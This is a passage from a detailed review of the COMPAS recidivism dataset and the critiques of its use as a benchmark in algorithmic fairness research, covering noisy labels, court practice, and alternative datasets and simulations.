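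Bao and colleagues also object to ProPublica's arbitrary threshold for "higher risk", a score of 5. A different threshold would give different false positive and false negative rates for the same COMPAS scores. In Barenstein's corrected data, people with a new arrest start to outnumber those without one at a score of almost 7. In the uncorrected file this happens slightly above 5, which might have justified ProPublica's choice. A label like "high risk" can also mean little on its own. When researchers validated another instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, in Kentucky, 26 percent of the people with the highest scores had a new arrest.

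### Attempts to correct for the errors

One technical reply is sensitivity analysis, which asks how large an error would have to be to overturn a result. In their 2020 paper on noisy labels, Fogliato and colleagues apply it to "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without an arrest. Let α be their share of a group, *q* the share with no new arrest, and *p* the share with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. If police arrest nobody falsely, the true false positive rate, FPR\*, must satisfy

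(*p* − α) / (*q* − α) ≤ FPR\* ≤ *p* / (*q* − α)

The lower limit applies if all the hidden recidivists had a higher-risk rating, and the upper limit if they all had a low one.

Fogliato and colleagues use this to test the popular view that the unequal error rates in COMPAS merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending. They assume that the labels of Black defendants are correct and set α to 0.12 for white defendants, so that both groups reoffend equally often. For white defendants in the two-year file, *p* is 0.142 and *q* is 0.606. Their true false positive rate is then between 5 and 29 percent, still well below the 44.8 percent for Black defendants. The equivalent formula for the false negative rate gives 37 to 60 percent, still above the 28.0 percent for Black defendants. The gaps remain whichever white defendants are the hidden recidivists, and in most cases they are larger than the recorded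 gaps.

This answers the popular reading only if white defendants are the ones whose offences go unrecorded. If police miss more offences by Black defendants, as the FBI figures for robbery and assault might suggest, the calculation has to start from different assumptions. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* concedes that its simplifying assumptions are implausible, and its supplement shows how to relax the assumption about Black defendants. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which recreates the analysis, warns that a sensitivity analysis based on unrealistic assumptions can give a dangerous false sense of security.

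Counterfactual evaluation addresses selective labels by estimating what detained people would have done if a judge had released them. Standard methods compare them with released people who have similar records, and assume that the records contain everything relevant to the judge's decision. Bao and colleagues doubt this assumption because judges also see case details and signs of community ties that are missing from the data. Before applying these methods to COMPAS, researchers must work out who was detained.

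A third approach is to model the label noise and correct for it in training. Bao and colleagues cite work showing that fairness constraints applied to biased labels can harm both accuracy and fairness, and that an adjusted loss function can compensate if each group's error rate is known. In the invented example, police miss 25 percent of the people who reoffend in Group 1 and 50 percent in Group 2. Dividing each group's recorded arrests by the share caught recovers the true figure of 400 for both groups (300/0.75 and 200/0.5).

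But a file with 300 and 200 arrests would look the same if only 300 and 200 people had reoffended and police had caught them all. The COMPAS data contains no record of true offending to distinguish these cases. The FBI database can't supply the missing rates either, because it omits unreported crimes and has no identifiers for following an offender over time. Surveys in which people report their own offences come closer to measuring true offending, but they mainly cover young people in particular places. A researcher who corrects the COMPAS labels therefore has to assume the error rates, and a different assumption can change which group the model appears to treat unfairly.

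## Distance from criminal justice practice, and how researchers have responded

Bao and colleagues argue that even if a researcher learned the true error rates and corrected every record, a fairness result on the corrected data would still reveal little about fairness in court. They were well placed to compare research with court practice, since their group included academics who work on algorithms at Stanford, Berkeley, Wellesley and Brown, two psychologists who study risk assessment (Sarah Desmarais and Samantha Zottola), the statistician Kristian Lum (then at Twitter), and Aaron Horowitz of the American Civil Liberties Union.

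### From score to decision

A prediction affects a defendant only when somebody acts on it, and local officials decide which scores lead to which recommendation. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted probability of re-arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the instrument. Officials can also ignore an instrument's instructions. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment rule out using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest scores when it adopted the instrument in 2015.

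In most places, a judge decides whether to follow the tool's recommendation, though Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically. Many judges disregard the tool even where the stated aim is to reduce the jail population. Some studies suggest that judges depart from its recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often when it recommends detention than when it recommends release. Bao and colleagues say it is not yet clear how these departures affect racial gaps in detention.

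An invented example shows why judges' departures from a model's recommendations could matter. A model flags 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups, with identical error rates, and recommends releasing the other 700. Judges detain everyone flagged, but they also detain 5 percent of those recommended for release in Group 1 (35 people) and 15 percent in Group 2 (105 people). The detention rates are then 33.5 and 40.5 percent, although the model would score perfectly on a fairness benchmark.

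Error rates also don't measure the consequences of each error. A false positive might lead to a weekly phone call in one county and jail in another. Bao and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it.

The score still matters because its errors affect defendants whenever judges follow it. But how much a fairer score would help depends on the judges and the county's rules, and ProPublica's data has no information on judges.

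### What gets lost in a methods paper

Bao and colleagues criticize methods papers, which propose a fairness measure or algorithm and use the data to show that it outperforms others. They exempt studies that use standard methods to learn about a particular instrument, which would include ProPublica's audit and Barenstein's check of it. They argue that methods papers use the dataset only to compare performance, so researchers have little reason to ask what the columns mean.

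One of their examples concerns equal opportunity, a fairness definition that requires equal true positive rates across groups. It makes sense when a positive prediction is something people want, like a loan. In the COMPAS data, however, the positive label is a new arrest, so a researcher who applies the definition mechanically treats a high-risk rating as a benefit. In ProPublica's table, among defendants with a new arrest, 72 percent of Black defendants and 52 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk rating. Under this use of the definition, COMPAS is unfair to white defendants, and the remedy is to rate more of them as high risk.

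One member of the group had noticed this mistake several times when reviewing for leading conferences. This evidence is anecdotal, but the mistake is easy to make. Bao and colleagues also object to papers that treat "granted bail" as the good outcome, because many defendants who are granted bail can't afford it and stay in jail.

Researchers also inherit value judgements with the prediction task. A model that predicts re-arrest serves a system that prevents crime by locking people up, rather than one that aims at rehabilitation. Using criminal history as a feature means accepting the laws and decisions that produced it. It also raises the questions of whether a conviction should still count if the offence is no longer a crime, and whether a missed court date should count forever. Different answers can lead to models that are about equally accurate, so researchers can't choose between them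 on accuracy alone.

Bao and colleagues argue that anyone who develops risk scores, even just hoping to improve them, takes a side in the debate over reform, because some reformers want to abolish pretrial detention or cash bail, and better scores could make the existing system look more legitimate. They don't say which side is right. Their argument seems correct for a paper that recommends its model to courts. It is less convincing for one that uses the dataset only to check an optimisation routine, although readers may not notice the difference.

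Fields with a longer history of studying risk assessment have stricter research practices. Psychologists generally test an instrument across its full range of scores instead of splitting people into high and low risk, and they have a 50-item checklist for reporting such studies. Shared terms can also cause confusion, because psychologists use "calibration" to mean that predicted risk agrees with observed risk, while fairness researchers often use it to mean that the same score implies the same likelihood for every group.

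### The recommendations

Bao and colleagues ask researchers not to do two things:

- use criminal justice datasets, COMPAS included, as "generic real-world examples" for demonstrating or testing a new fairness method or metric;
- draw broad conclusions about criminal justice practice from such datasets alone.

They want researchers who use criminal justice data to understand how courts would use the model, preferably by working with criminal justice researchers, to describe its limitations and to avoid overselling the results. They explicitly do not ask researchers to give up such data. They also say that if authors include COMPAS only because they think reviewers expect a real-world dataset, reviewers should encourage "well-designed simulations instead".

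Bao and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't find such partners could write datasheets, which document a dataset's origins and flaws, or model cards, which do the same for a model. These researchers could also identify the assumptions behind a fairness algorithm, test whether it still works when those assumptions are slightly wrong, and look for problems in the standard accuracy measures.

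### The case for continued use

The main argument for keeping the dataset is that researchers can compare new results with earlier ones. Courts and jails also perform the task in practice, and the records are real, with gaps and mistakes, rather than invented by the researcher to make a method look good.

Comparison with earlier work is the weakest of these arguments. Simson, Fabris and Kern found eight different treatments of race, so published results often come from different versions of the data. Researchers can avoid this by rerunning the older methods, but they could do that on any dataset.

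Results on COMPAS also depend on chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the dataset have very different error rates for the same groups. Combining many models into an ensemble gave state-of-the-art accuracy and a gap in false positive rates between groups of 1.8 to 3 percentage points, compared with 18 points for the ordinary logistic regression of Zafar and colleagues. The two experiments may differ in their groups and features, but comparing a few individual models can't establish how unfair a typical model is.

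The other two arguments are stronger. Real records can show that a method works only on tidy data, and a researcher has less freedom to rig them. The COMPAS data is adequate for a narrow claim, such as "this method reduces the gap in recorded false positives and lowers recorded accuracy by one point". But any other table with groups and unequal base rates would also be adequate, and if that table has nothing to do with crime, nobody will mistake the result for advice to judges. Fabris and colleagues also see a "mixed picture", in which the dataset was extremely useful for drawing attention to fairness but has several limitations as an all-purpose benchmark.

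### Papers with and without a caveat

Some researchers have kept the dataset and added a warning. In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) respond directly to Bao and colleagues. Their method, FAIM, adjusts a model's scores to reach a chosen compromise between three fairness criteria that can't all hold at once: calibration within groups, equal average scores for people with the outcome, and equal average scores for people without it. They accept that the COMPAS data has no reliable ground truth and say they use it only for technical comparison with earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. However, that work is best known for proving that the criteria conflict, and the COMPAS results compare FAIM with the original scores.

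Unlike most researchers, Zehlike and colleagues adjust the COMPAS scores themselves, using a method called FAIM. In their analysis by sex, FAIM changed the risk category only for people with a score of 5, the lowest score above the threshold. A higher-risk rating was right for 49.5 percent of the men with that score and 38.7 percent of the women. When set to favor calibration, FAIM moved these women to low risk, which was right for 61.3 percent of them, and kept the men at higher risk. Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning COMPAS because "it seems futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing."

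Part of that verdict rests on a misreading. They treat a score of 1 as a 10 percent chance of re-arrest, so they expect a rating based on it to be right at least 90 percent of the time. But COMPAS scores are deciles, which rank a person against a reference group and aren't probabilities. Even so, the caveat fits the paper, which doesn't present its COMPAS results as progress for defendants.

*Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the heavy criticism of the dataset and says it uses COMPAS "only to support comparison against previous works". Its abstract reports improvements of up to 22.5, 44.1 and 40.1 percent on three fairness measures. The first and third figures come from COMPAS, but the abstract doesn't name the dataset or mention its problems.

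Sahyouni and colleagues also ran the three rival methods themselves, so they did not need COMPAS for a fair comparison. Their baseline on the dataset was poor, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for people with and without a new arrest) of 58.4 percent, compared with about 65 percent for the COMPAS score itself in the two-year file.

Xiao, Xue and colleagues give no such warning in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (December 2025). They test a method that changes the recorded race or sex of some people in the training data so that group membership no longer predicts the label. They write that their five benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning for fairness research". Their COMPAS data covers 7,214 people, 54.9 percent of them with no new arrest. This is the uncorrected two-year file, which includes 998 extra people. Barenstein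 had reported the mistake more than six years earlier.

Their results for two of the six models, XGBoost and LightGBM, also appear to have been swapped between COMPAS and a dataset of credit card defaults, which someone familiar with the data might have caught. Before any intervention, the other four models are right for 65 to 68 percent of people on COMPAS, which is normal, but XGBoost and LightGBM reach 81 and 82 percent. On the credit card data, these two models are right for only 67 percent, although always predicting "no default" would be right for 78 percent.

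Xiao and colleagues also make the kind of claim that worried Bao and colleagues. They write that an earlier method, FairMask, improves racial fairness in the COMPAS software that US courts use, and that such improvements make it easier to deploy existing software in predominantly Black regions. FairMask replaces the protected attributes in a model's inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, and the software's calculation is secret, so a FairMask result for race on this data must be about some other model.

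A good datasheet might prevent some of these mistakes, but the existing one, by Criminal Justice Datasheets, would not have revealed the 998 extra people. It cites the critique by Bao and colleagues, but under known errors it mentions only mistyped names and dates of birth.

### Do the alternatives answer the critique?

One alternative is a bigger and better criminal justice dataset. *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) offers 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin's circuit courts. The researchers paid $12,500 for a year of electronic access to the records, and left defendants' names, addresses and dates of birth out of the published attributes. The dataset includes five racial groups, detailed criminal histories, sentences and codes that identify cases with the same judge. The judge codes let researchers study how decisions differ between judges, which the COMPAS data does not allow.

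Despite its size, the dataset still has measurement problems. The agency that files a case generally supplies the defendant's race, and the court system calls this information subjective. About 5 percent of defendants appear as white in some cases and as another race in others. The dataset includes only convictions, and its main label is a new offence in the court records within two years of judgment.

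Nobody has matching records of how long each person spent in jail, so Ash and colleagues treat the outcome as missing for sentences above 180 days. Someone who serves a full 180 days has only about 18 months to reoffend. To identify violent reoffending, Ash and colleagues had GPT-4 sort about 45,000 charge descriptions into violent and non-violent, with no measure of its accuracy.

The WCLD paper states these limits openly, and its dataset looks much better than COMPAS for studying courts. But the paper also offers the dataset for benchmarking fairness algorithms, and the advice against generic benchmarks applies to data from Wisconsin as much as to data from Broward County.

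Researchers can also test methods on many datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) introduce FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with software that prepares them in a standard way. They combined the datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 scenarios, and ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each, with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models.

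No method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably between scenarios. In many runs, the intervention changed a score by 0.01 or less. A method's performance depended partly on how easily the other features predict the protected attribute. Differences in base rates, the property that made COMPAS attractive, affected some methods a lot and others hardly at all. Outperforming other methods on COMPAS, or on any other single dataset, is therefore weak evidence that a method works in general.

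FairGround addresses the complaint that researchers rely on a few familiar datasets and prepare them inconsistently. It doesn't make the labels more accurate, and it could worsen the loss of context, since a researcher who runs 44 datasets through one script is unlikely to study how each was created. Simson and colleagues also merged groups into a majority and a minority to suit all seven methods, and this hides differences between smaller groups.

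Narla (September 2026) found in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that keeping the small groups also causes problems. Narla tested separate decision thresholds for each group in eight evaluations that draw on seven data sources, including COMPAS, student grades and farm loans. The method often reduced large disparities, but it made things worse in three of the four cases where the disparity was small to begin with.

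On COMPAS, Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of positive predictions, before and after the intervention:

| Model | All six racial groups | Groups of at least 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |

The method seems to backfire for two of the three models when all six groups are included, but it helps all three when only the larger groups are. Eight of the 1,235 people in the test set, seven Asian defendants and one Native American, account for the difference. The gaps of 0.714, 0.857 and 0.571 equal 5/7, 6/7 and 4/7, which can arise when a group of seven is compared with a group of one.

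Narla also found a misleading improvement in the fairness measure. On Lending Club loans, the method removed a large gap between income groups by predicting default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every group, twice the actual rate. Testing in several domains helps catch such problems, but only if researchers examine the predictions as well as the summary figures.

Of these alternatives, only simulation gives researchers the true outcomes. The researcher decides who reoffends, hides some offences to imitate policing, trains a model on what remains, and checks it against the full record. Zehlike and colleagues used a simpler simulation for FAIM, with 100,000 imaginary loan applicants in two groups. Each applicant has a true score and a predicted score, both drawn from bell curves, and the predictions overrate one group and underrate the other. Aiming for calibration raised accuracy from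 85.2 to 88.5 percent, whereas the overall changes on COMPAS were negligible.

That result shows that FAIM can repair the kind of error its designers built into the simulated data, but not that courts or lenders make such errors. Simulation lacks the main advantage of real records, because researchers can invent a world that suits their method. Zehlike and colleagues considered removing some simulated outcomes to imitate missing data, but they would have had to choose among endless possible causes for the gaps.

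Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the assumptions, such as the share of offences that police miss in each group, and reporting where the method starts to fail. They can also start with real records and simulate only the part they want to study, as Ash, Goel and colleagues did in earlier work with subsets of WCLD. This keeps the other columns realistic, but the researcher still has to choose how the simulated part behaves.
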